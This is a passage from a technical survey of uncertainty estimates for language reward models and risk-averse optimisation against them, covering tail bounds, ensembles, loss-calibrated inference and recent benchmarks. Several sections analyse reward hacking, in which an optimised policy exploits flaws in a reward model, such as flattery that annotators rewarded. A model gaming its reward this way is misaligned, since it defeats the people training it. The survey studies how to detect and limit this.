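Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well for a simple method. It divides all of a trained model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by one constant chosen on validation data. On science questions from a data set called ARC-Challenge, it lowered the smallest model's calibration error from 0.363 to 0.084. An ensemble of ten lowered the error only to 0.245 and dropout only to 0.348, while a variational method called BLoB lowered it to 0.045. Laplace-LoRA gave inconsistent results. On the easier ARC questions, it cut the calibration error of a 0.6-billion-parameter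 model from 0.168 to 0.050 but raised that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.084 to 0.159.

Temperature scaling shows that a method can greatly improve calibration without providing anything a cautious rule could use. Applied to a Bradley-Terry reward model, it would divide every reward by the same number. The predicted preference probabilities would change, but best-of-n would return the same responses. There would also still be only one reward function, and so no distribution over reward functions whose tail the rule could use.

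The Bayesian methods were most useful when data were scarce. On a commonsense reasoning task, they gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning with a few hundred examples, but the advantage had disappeared by about 10,000. On medical scans with heavy noise added, ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their wrong answers, whereas BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and two other Bayesian methods became much less certain. Temperature scaling was competitive here too. In active learning, which started from ten labelled examples, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave the correct answers higher probability than ordinary fine-tuning did. BLoB did about as well as dropout in this test, despite its large lead in calibration.

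Expected calibration error also averages over all predictions, so it can hide a serious problem in a small group of them. Suppose a reward model predicts the preferred response in 1,000 test pairs, with 95% confidence each time. In 20 of the pairs, one response exploits a flaw in the model, and the model is right on only 4 of these. If it is right on 946 of the other 980, its overall accuracy is 95% and its calibration error is zero. Yet responses that exploit such flaws could make up most of what an optimiser finds.

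Checking the tail directly would take far more test data than these benchmarks contain. The medical scan collection has 358 test questions, so its worst 1% is three or four questions. The worst 1% of CIFAR-10H is 100 images, but they are all ordinary photographs.

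## When a tail measure magnifies an error in the posterior

An approximate posterior may match the exact one closely on average and still be badly wrong about the worst tenth of its scores. A general bound limits how much larger the tail error can be than the mean error, but this bound loosens as the tail fraction shrinks.

### A bound, and a posterior that misses a mode

The bound uses the Wasserstein distance $W$. It is the least effort that turns one distribution into another, where effort means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For scores on a line, it equals the area between the two quantile curves. With $r$ for the score under the exact posterior and $\tilde r$ for the score under the approximation,

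$$W = \int_0^1 \big|\mathrm{VaR}_u(r) - \mathrm{VaR}_u(\tilde r)\big|\,du.$$

The mean is the average of all the quantiles, so the two means differ by at most $W$. CVaR integrates only the quantiles below $q$ and divides the result by $q$, which gives

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_q(r) - \mathrm{CVaR}_q(\tilde r)\big| \le \frac{W}{q}.$$

Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove the same inequality from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

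An approximation that misses a mode can reach this limit. Suppose policy A is worth 0.2 under every reward function, while policy B is worth 1 under 95% of the exact posterior and −9 under the other 5%. An approximation that covers only the larger mode, the group of reward functions with 95% of the probability, treats B as certain to be worth 1. Correcting B's distribution means moving 5% of the probability by 10 units, so $W = 0.5$.

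| Tail fraction $q$ | Exact CVaR of B | Approximate CVaR of B | Error | $W/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | −9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | −9 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

B has the higher mean under both distributions. At $q = 0.1$, A has the higher CVaR under the exact posterior but B does under the approximation, so only the cautious decision goes wrong. The approximation changes the choice by mean only if A is worth between 0.5 and 1, but it changes the choice by CVaR whenever A is worth between −4 and 1, a range ten times as wide. In the last row, the error stops growing because no score lies below −9.

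Other kinds of error are magnified much less. Adding 0.5 to every score also gives $W = 0.5$, but it changes the mean and every CVaR by only 0.5. If a Gaussian's standard deviation is too small by $\delta$, then $W$ is $0.80\,\delta$ and CVaR at $q = 0.1$ is off by $1.755\,\delta$, a magnification of 2.2 instead of 10. A small tail fraction is therefore dangerous mainly when the approximation omits a rare group of very unfavourable reward functions.

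Variational inference minimises the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, but this divergence is only $\log(1/0.95)$, or 0.051 nats, when the approximation copies the larger mode exactly and omits the smaller one. We also cannot tell from the comparisons with HMC how large $W$ is for reward models. To guarantee a CVaR accurate to within 0.5, $W$ would have to be at most 0.05 at $q = 0.1$ and at most 0.005 at $q = 0.01$.

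Mixing the mean with CVaR, as Brown and colleagues do, reduces the magnification in proportion to the weight on the mean. With equal weights and $q = 0.1$, the limit on the error is $5.5\,W$. Entropic risk has no limit of this form, because the exponential can turn a small movement of probability into an arbitrarily large change. At $\beta = 1$, the exact entropic risk of B is −6.0, but the approximation gives 1.

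VaR is more fragile than CVaR. At $q = 0.05$, the VaR of B jumps from −9 to 1 if the probability of the bad mode drops from 5% to 4.9%, while CVaR moves only from −9 to −8.8. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that arbitrarily small changes to a distribution can cause such jumps when the distribution has negligible probability near the threshold. They point out that CVaR uses the same threshold internally, so an algorithm that searches for a policy and a threshold together can still become unstable.

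### Estimating a tail from a few draws

A small ensemble gives little information about the tail, even if its members are exact draws from the posterior. With five draws, there is a 77% chance that none comes from B's bad mode, in which case the estimated CVaR at $q = 0.1$ is 1. Otherwise the lowest draw, and so the estimate, is −9. The estimate is never the true value of −4, and its average is −1.3, which is 2.7 too high. It takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of sampling the bad mode at least once.

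Estimates of CVaR from independent draws tend to be too high for any distribution, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes a maximum over thresholds, and the maximum of a noisy average is, on average, at least as high as the maximum of the true average. Hahami and colleagues show that the direct estimate of entropic risk is also biased upward, by an amount that grows with $s/\beta$. For a Gaussian posterior with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the exact entropic risk is −2.5, but an estimate from five draws can't fall below their minimum, which averages −1.16.

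That minimum is also only about as cautious, on average, as the CVaR of the same Gaussian at $q = 0.3$. Matching CVaR at $q = 0.1$ would take about 16 draws. The minimum is noisy too, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Penalties for spread are also imprecise when the ensemble is small. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members.

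How many draws are enough depends on the shape of the tail. To estimate B's mean with a standard error of 0.5 takes 19 draws. For its CVaR at $q = 0.1$, the same precision takes about 1,900. A result in Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, explains the factor of 100. If the chance of scoring below the maximum $r_{\max}$ is smaller than $q$, the tail contains every bad outcome plus some of the best ones, and

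$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(r) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r] - (1-q)\,r_{\max}}{q}.$$

For B, the CVaR is $(0.5 - 0.9)/0.1 = -4$. Dividing by 0.1 makes any error in the estimated mean ten times as large in the CVaR. The magnification is much smaller for a Gaussian posterior, where the CVaR needs about four times as many draws as the mean.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) gives a guarantee for continuous distributions whose tails fall off at least exponentially. The number of draws it requires for a small error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/(q\varepsilon)^2$. Reducing $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would require 100 times as many draws, far more than the three to ten reward models in commonly used ensembles.

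#### Spending the draws on the tail

Where draws are expensive, an evaluator can try to concentrate them on whatever drives the tail. Bourigault and colleagues do this for a fixed policy that acts in several steps, in a setting where the evaluator can restart from any state. Their method, tail-influence sampling, has three stages:

1. Take a small pilot sample of what happens next from each state and action, and fit a provisional model.
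2. Calculate how strongly random variation at each state and action affects the estimated CVaR.
3. Divide the remaining samples in proportion to those effects, with a small share spread evenly.

On a slippery version of CliffWalking, a grid game in which an agent walks beside a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs of the policy using the same resources. Its error was 41% lower than that of sampling states in proportion to how often the policy visits them.

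If the pilot misses a rare disaster, the state that causes it looks harmless and gets few further samples. In a test where language models reviewed their own answers over six calls, the method's error was 1.38 times that of even sampling for one model and 1.77 times for another. Averaging the tail-based shares with shares based on visits brought the error below a tenth of that of even sampling for all six models. On questions about financial reports, however, errors were often rarer than the tail fraction, so CVaR moved with the mean. On these questions, a version that used influence on the mean instead of the tail was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

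The experiments concern chance outcomes under known rewards. A similar scheme for a posterior over reward functions would draw more samples from regions of weight space that produce low scores. It would face the same difficulty, because a small pilot can easily miss a rare mode such as B's.

### Heavy tails

Estimation becomes harder still when extreme scores are not vanishingly rare. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power $1+\lambda'$ is finite, for some $\lambda'$ between 0 and 1. The error in an estimated CVaR then shrinks in proportion to

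$$\frac{1}{q}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{\lambda'/(1+\lambda')},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. When $\lambda' = 1$ (finite variance), halving the error takes four times as many draws. When $\lambda' = 0.5$, it takes eight times as many.

Small errors in the posterior also matter more. Suppose an approximation gives a response a score of 0 with certainty, but the exact posterior gives it −10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The exact CVaR at $q = 0.1$ is −1, while the approximation gives 0. If the missing probability is 0.01% and the score there is −100, the exact CVaR is −0.1. Both exact distributions have the same mean square, but the omitted probability is 100 times smaller in the second case and the error is only ten times smaller. Mulumudi and colleagues show that this square-root relation between the error and the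 omitted probability is the worst case for distributions with a bounded mean square.

In one constructed example, one of two options has the better CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse the choice based on the data. With a heavy-tailed distribution of infinite variance, the probability of drawing such a fragile data set falls only as a power of the sample size $n$. If moments up to order 1.5 are finite, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The losses in this example vary with $n$, so it shows that such reversals are possible but not that they are typical.

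The prior mostly determines whether a posterior over rewards has heavy tails, because comparisons provide little information about how bad a very bad response is. A linear head with a Gaussian prior has light tails. In a deep network, products of Gaussian weights from successive layers have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but their variance is finite. The slowest rates would apply only under a heavy-tailed prior, which someone might choose because they took catastrophic rewards seriously.

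The standard statistical remedy does not suit that purpose well. Prashanth and colleagues restore a strong guarantee by discarding any observation above a limit that rises slowly as the sample grows, but setting the limit requires a known bound on one of the distribution's moments. With a posterior over rewards, this method would discard the sampled reward functions under which the response is worst.

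### What an optimiser selects

The bounds so far treat the options as fixed in advance, but an optimiser searches among many options, and errors affect which one it returns. Suppose one response has a known reward of 1, and 100 others have a true reward of 0 but estimates with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates is 2.5 on average, so picking the response with the highest estimate almost always returns one whose true reward is 0. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Subtracting two standard deviations from each of the 100 estimates reduces the chance of a wrong pick to 13%.

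This works only if the standard deviations are right. If the reported standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1 for ten of the 100 responses, the chance of a wrong pick rises to 74%, and the wrong pick is usually one of those ten. Pessimism stops the optimiser from favouring responses merely because their rewards are overestimated, but it makes the optimiser favour responses whose uncertainty is understated. Sampling error alone can cause this. With five independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one for about 9% of responses.

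A Bayesian who knew that most such responses are worth about 0 would shrink the estimates towards 0. The theorem about exact posterior means implies that this would avoid the curse without any penalty, but trained reward models are not guaranteed to avoid it.

#### The cost of an error under a KL penalty

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the true reward lost through optimising a learned reward. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\eta$ the learned reward minus the true one, and $\pi^*$ the policy that would result from optimising $r^*$ with KL coefficient $\lambda$. The loss is

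$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(1 - \frac{e^{\eta/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{\eta/\lambda}]}\Big)\right).$$

They conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$. The formula also shows that the loss depends on more than the error's size. If $\eta$ is statistically independent of $r^*$ under the starting policy, the loss is zero at a given $\lambda$, though the policy moves further from its starting point than it needs to. The loss comes from errors that give high scores to bad responses.

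How often the optimised policy produces an exploit can depend sharply on $\lambda$. Suppose the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses. The reward model gives the exploit a reward of 2, but its true reward is −1. All other responses have a true and learned reward of 0. The exploit then makes up 0.5% of the optimised policy's responses with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 69% with $\lambda = 0.2$. If the posterior standard deviation of the exploit's reward is 1, subtracting one standard deviation from the learned reward lowers the exploit's share from 69% to 1.5%.

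Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured how close real optimisers come to the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. On summarisation and safety tasks, best-of-n with $n$ up to 10,000 came very close, while two reinforcement-learning methods and DPO fell well short. Best-of-n would be just as effective at finding errors in a pessimistic score.

### Errors that retuning can and cannot remove

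A developer can correct some errors in the reported uncertainty by adjusting the penalty. If every reported standard deviation is half its true value, doubling the multiplier $k$ in $\mu - ks$ restores every score exactly. Adjusting $k$ cannot correct an error that changes which responses look most uncertain. The table compares two responses. X has a mean of 2 and a true standard deviation of 2, and Y has a mean of 1 and a true standard deviation of 0.5.

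| Reported standard deviations | X and Y at $k = 1$ | X and Y at $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 and 0.5) | 0 and 0.5, picks Y | −2 and 0, picks Y |
| All halved (1 and 0.25) | 1 and 0.75, picks X | 0 and 0.5, picks Y |
| Wrong order (0.4 and 0.5) | 1.6 and 0.5, picks X | 1.2 and 0, picks X |

In the last row X wins at every positive $k$, because it has both the higher mean and the lower reported uncertainty.

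Hahami and colleagues suggest that the freely tuned weight on the variance in earlier experiments may have been compensating for errors in the variance's scale. Their own proposal sets the weight by theory, so it needs a variance of the right scale. Retuning the weight instead would require the developer to measure the true reward of optimised responses at several settings, which in practice means asking people.

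CVaR is harder to retune than a penalty. If a Gaussian posterior's standard deviations are all half the true values, CVaR at $q = 0.1$ is only as cautious as CVaR at $q = 0.45$ under the correct posterior. To compensate, the developer would have to lower $q$ to about 0.0006. The Gaussian formula can compute CVaR at that level, but an estimate from a small ensemble can't go below the ensemble's lowest value.

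#### Shared error

To see how much of its error an ensemble can miss when its members share mistakes, suppose that each member's score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. In a large ensemble,

$$\text{reported spread} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{typical error of the mean} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the spread is $0.32\,\sigma$ and the error is $0.95\,\sigma$, so the spread is about a third of the true uncertainty. The two are equal at $\rho = 0.5$, which is also the correlation for exact draws from a correct posterior, because the true reward function then behaves like one more draw and every member's error is measured from it. A well-calibrated ensemble therefore has correlated errors, and a correlation above 0.5 is a sign of overconfidence.

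Adding members doesn't help much. At $\rho = 0.9$, the error of the mean is $0.96\,\sigma$ with five members and $0.95\,\sigma$ with infinitely many. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy optimised against its average approaches that of a policy optimised against the expected reward model, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members. Any bias in the expected reward model remains. They use this result to explain the shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues observed in ensembles.

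Even without bias, the theorem offers limited reassurance because its rate omits a large constant. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the constant in the bound may be as large as 110,000, so the guarantee would be useful only with an enormous ensemble.

If $\rho$ were 0.9 for every response, tripling the penalty would correct the scale. But $\rho$ probably varies. The ensemble members may disagree about an unusual but honest answer, yet agree about a style of flattery that annotators rewarded throughout the training data. Suppose the ensemble reports a standard deviation of one third instead of 1 for the earlier exploit with a learned reward of 2. With a penalty of one standard deviation and $\lambda = 0.2$, the exploit makes up 29% of the policy's responses instead of 1.5%. Tripling the penalty would bring this back to 1.5%, but it would also triple the deduction for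 honest answers whose reported uncertainty was already correct.

### Fitting the approximation to the decision

If a decision depends on one part of the posterior, we can try to make the approximation accurate there, even if it becomes less accurate elsewhere. Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed this in 2011 and called it loss-calibrated inference. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) extended it from choices among a few classes to numerical decisions.

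Let $u(\theta,h) \ge 0$ be the utility of decision $h$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and let $Q$ be the approximate posterior. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}[u(\theta,h)] \;\ge\; -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) + \mathbb{E}_Q[\log u(\theta,h)].$$

Ordinary variational inference maximises only the KL term. The calibrated version maximises the whole right-hand side over both $Q$ and $h$. If $Q$ could take any shape, the best choice would be proportional to $p(\theta\mid D)\,u(\theta,h)$, the posterior reweighted by utility.

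The logarithm makes the result depend on where zero utility is set. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that adding a constant to every utility weakens the calibration, and that a very large constant removes it. The effect of calibration is strongest when the worst possible utility is exactly zero. This is a difficulty for rewards learned from comparisons, which have no natural zero and often no lowest value.

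#### A calibration that hides the tail

Loss calibration targets expected utility, which can make risk-sensitive decisions less cautious. Policy B has utility 0 at a reward of −9 and utility 10 at a reward of 1, so reweighting the posterior by utility removes the mode at −9. The bound is then tight and gives the correct expected utility of 9.5, but a CVaR calculated from this $Q$ would be 1.

Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, give a more general formulation that can serve a cautious decision-maker. Written for rewards, the cautious version scores each decision by

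$$\min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\},$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a family of tractable distributions. This is the adversary behind entropic risk, restricted to distributions that a computer can handle. The intractable denominator of Bayes' rule adds the same constant to the score of every decision, so it doesn't affect the choice. Loss-calibrated inference is a special case, with the logarithm of a loss in place of the reward, and it then reweights the posterior towards large losses instead of large utilities.

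For B with $\beta = 1$, an adversary restricted to a single mode would choose the bad one. The expected reward there is −9 and the KL divergence is $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0, for a total of −6.0, almost exactly the true entropic risk. The method can therefore recover a mode that ordinary variational inference misses. However, a gradient-based algorithm that starts in the larger mode may never reach the smaller one. Any restriction on the adversary makes the computed value too high, so any remaining error leads to too little caution.

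Jaiswal and colleagues bound the gap between the resulting decision and the best one in terms of the number of observations and the KL divergence between the approximation and the posterior. They assume that some setting of the model's parameters generated the data, so their analysis does not cover misspecification.

#### Tests of loss calibration

The measured gains from calibration are small. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a loss that penalises overestimates more than underestimates and makes the 20th percentile the best prediction. On a small standard data set about coaching in eight schools, calibration reduced the average loss by 1%. On a model of how often 1,000 people listened to 100 musicians, it reduced several kinds of loss by 1 to 4%. Ordinary variational inference was about ten times as fast.

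Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, tested the case of a missed mode. An operator takes noisy readings of a nuclear reactor's temperature and has to decide whether to shut it down. The exact posterior has two modes, and the smaller one lies above the melting point, so the best decision is to shut the reactor down. Ordinary variational inference and expectation propagation, which matches means and variances for one observation at a time, each produced a Gaussian that missed the smaller mode. Both Gaussians led to the decision to leave the reactor running.

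Loss-calibrated variational inference made the same mistake, possibly because its reweighting depends on the decision being evaluated. When that decision is to leave the reactor on, the utility of a meltdown is zero, so the calibration pushes $Q$ further from the dangerous mode. Morais and Pillow's own method adds the utility to expectation propagation as if it were one more observation. The resulting Gaussian fitted the posterior poorly overall but covered the dangerous mode and led to the right decision.

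That success did not carry over to their broader tests, where calibration made no significant difference to either method. These tests used simulated classification problems with 15 data points each, varied how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, and measured lost utility on a scale from 0 (the best decisions) to 1 (the worst). The choice of approximation mattered far more. Losses were 0.05 to 0.15 with variational inference and less than 0.002 with expectation propagation. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from a better general-purpose approximation than from calibrating a poor one.

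An alternative is to keep the approximation unchanged and correct the decision rule. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) call the gains from loss calibration "meagre" and train a small neural network to choose a decision from 20 quantiles of the approximate predictive distribution. On the same listening data, the network reduced the asymmetric losses by 7 to 24%, but it did not improve on the ordinary rule for squared error. In another experiment, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, but the network still produced nearly optimal decisions.

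The network learns from observed outcomes, which limits its use with reward models. A developer would need true rewards for responses like those the optimiser will produce. A network trained on ordinary responses would learn how the approximation errs on those responses, and its correction could fail on an exploit just as the reward model does.

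## How well uncertainty estimates for language reward models match their errors

A cautious rule needs uncertainty estimates that are large where the reward model is wrong. Developers can check for this on held-out data before they optimise any policy against the model.

### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They started all members of an ensemble from the same pretrained weights, gave each a new random final layer, and trained each on a bootstrap sample of comparisons between summaries.

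To compare the ensembles with a known preference probability, which human labels don't provide, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human feedback, treated its predictions as the truth and used it to label data for the ensembles. An ensemble's error on each pair of summaries was the KL divergence between its prediction and that model's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated against human labels, so good calibration did not mean that disagreement among members was a good guide to error.

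With a correlation of 0.36, many errors go undetected. If the rankings by uncertainty and by error were related like correlated Gaussian variables, only about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors would fall among the most uncertain tenth of pairs, and another quarter would fall in the less uncertain half. In active learning with 4,096 labels, choosing the pairs on which ensemble members disagreed most worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

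Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. The correlations between standard deviation and error do not establish this on their own, because even an exact posterior would not give a correlation near 1. Each error is a single draw, so it can be small even where the standard deviation is large. Suppose about two-thirds of the exact standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and errors are Gaussian. The correlation would then be about 0.4, or about 0.25 if each standard deviation were estimated from three draws. Both values are close to the measured correlations.

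Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) later got more encouraging results in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained a model that takes two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards, so arbitrary constants cancel. A Gaussian-process layer makes its uncertainty grow with distance from the training pairs. On two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertainty was also higher on these benchmarks than on data like the training set. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger but slower language-model judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. Choosing which pairs to send requires only a rough ranking by uncertainty, whereas a pessimistic reward also depends on the size of each uncertainty estimate.

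### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compared four methods under one procedure in February 2026:

| Method | Set-up | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of rank-16 corrections, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer of a DPO-trained model | 4 billion |
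| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on frozen features | 32 billion |

The researchers trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All final tests used RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

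#### Confident and correct, confident and wrong

Each method gives a response a reward and an uncertainty $u$, from which *RewardUQ* builds an interval of $\pm\beta u$ around the reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all test pairs on which the model is confident and ranks the responses correctly. The confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With $w$ for the share of pairs ranked correctly, the study combines the two rates into one ranking score:

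$$\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}.$$

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen features improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, because its features were better. With general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the language model itself.

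Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell with size, but more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. A model can make fewer confident errors and still be more overconfident. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the confident-false rate falls from 4% to 3%, the share of errors that are confident rises from 20% to 30%. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but were slightly overconfident when they did not.

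The ranking score suits active learning and data filtering better than it suits cautious decisions. For example, two models might each rank 100 pairs correctly and 10 wrongly. The first is confident in 40 of its correct rankings and 2 of its wrong ones, while the second is confident in 70 correct rankings and 5 wrong ones. The second model scores higher, 0.52 against 0.33, but a developer who fears disasters might well prefer the first because it makes fewer confident errors.

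Requiring non-overlapping intervals is also an awkward test of confidence in a comparison, because it is much stricter for some pairs than for others. If both responses have a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 4. With independent errors, that threshold is 2.8 standard deviations of the gap. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might when both responses share an unfamiliar prompt, the threshold is 8.9 standard deviations.

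#### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* also converts the reward intervals into lower and upper bounds on the probability that one response beats the other. It sorts the lower bounds into bins and measures how far the average bound in each bin exceeds the actual share of wins, counting no error if the average is below that share. The expected bound calibration error is the weighted average of these errors over the bins. Upper bounds give the same number, because a lower bound on one response's probability of winning determines an upper bound on its rival's.

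Ordinary calibration error was mostly below 0.10, and bound calibration error was mostly below 0.04. The main exception was the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose bound calibration error rose sharply.

These low numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A reward model with no uncertainty has identical lower and upper bounds, and its bound error is half its ordinary calibration error, so an ordinary error of 0.08 would give a bound error of 0.04. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would give an error of zero but would not help a decision-maker.

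The Bayesian linear head shows that a very narrow interval can still have a low bound error. Its $\beta$ is 0.5, while the head ensemble and dropout use 2. Where data are plentiful, its standard deviation is also at most half the properly weighted one, so the interval extends at most a quarter of a proper standard deviation each way and would contain no more than about 20% of a Gaussian posterior. The bound error was still below 0.01 for the two models the study examines most closely, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The measure mainly tests whether the central predictions are calibrated, but a CVaR depends on values far outside such an interval.

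### Models that predict a distribution of rewards

Some reward models output a spread directly, in a single pass. The training objective determines whether this spread represents ignorance or disagreement among annotators.

#### A Gaussian for each response

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PURM, a model that gives each response a Gaussian reward distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the Gaussians of the two responses being compared and maximises the likelihood of the labels. A smaller standard deviation raises that likelihood when the model ranks a pair correctly but lowers it when the ranking is wrong. On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter version was 84.2% accurate, compared with 84.8% for an ensemble of five and 82.9% for a single ordinary reward model.

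Sun and colleagues tested PURM's uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the training labels. It rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of disagreement should. The ensemble's uncertainty did not follow this pattern, but an ensemble's spread is meant to reflect ignorance and need not rise when labels conflict. PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, which the researchers take as evidence that it captures epistemic uncertainty too. The training objective gives little support for this, because duplicating every label would leave the best-fitting spread unchanged, as it does for dropout. The researchers also did not measure whether the model made more errors on the unfamiliar data.

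Comparisons barely determine the spread of reward estimates. A reward gap of 1 with no spread predicts a 73% preference, and so does a mean gap of 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that, for models that use a normal curve instead of the logistic one, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant changes none of the predicted preferences. PURM's logistic curve rules out this exact rescaling, but its data still constrain the spread only through preference probabilities. Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two labels per response that show whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. They interpret the resulting variance as annotator disagreement.

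PURM does not use the standard deviation itself as its uncertainty. It uses the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, where the overlap of two Gaussians is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

This makes an unusually high score look certain. Suppose that every standard deviation is 1, most responses have means near 0, and an exploit has a mean of 5. The exploit's overlap with each ordinary response is 0.04, while the ordinary responses' overlap with one another is nearly 1. With the penalty weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues chose, ordinary responses lose about 10 points and the exploit loses 0.4. In their reinforcement-learning runs, this penalty still worked better than one based on the standard deviation. Its best win rate against GPT-4o was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for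 an ordinary reward model.

#### A distribution set by examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give their model a few example comparisons along with each new pair of responses. The model predicts a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability that the first response wins. One output sets the distribution's mean, and another sets its concentration, or how narrow it is.

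Under ideal training, the concentration would measure neither the model's ignorance about a pair nor annotators' disagreement about it. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the loss for a pair is lowest at a concentration of $2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the weight on a penalty for departing from the prior. With eight examples and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value is 82 for every pair, no matter how familiar the pair is or whether annotators disagree about it. A real network may not reach this optimum.

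To test calibration, the researchers reversed the preference in a chosen share of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. The average gap between the two shares was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64, so the model follows a mixture of preferences fairly well. However, the researchers used only the mean of the Beta distribution and didn't compare its concentration with the model's errors.

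#### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

A third design learns from numerical ratings of single responses. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model, UARM, to predict quantiles of a response's rating. They then use a held-out calibration set to find how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must contain to cover 90% of ratings. This step is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees the coverage even if the model is wrong, provided that new responses and calibration responses are exchangeable. In practice, this means that they come from the same source.

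The quantiles describe how much ratings vary among responses that the model treats as similar, so they mostly capture disagreement and other unpredictable variation. Calibration adjusts the intervals for the model's average error, but it does not isolate the uncertainty about a particular response that comes from lack of knowledge.

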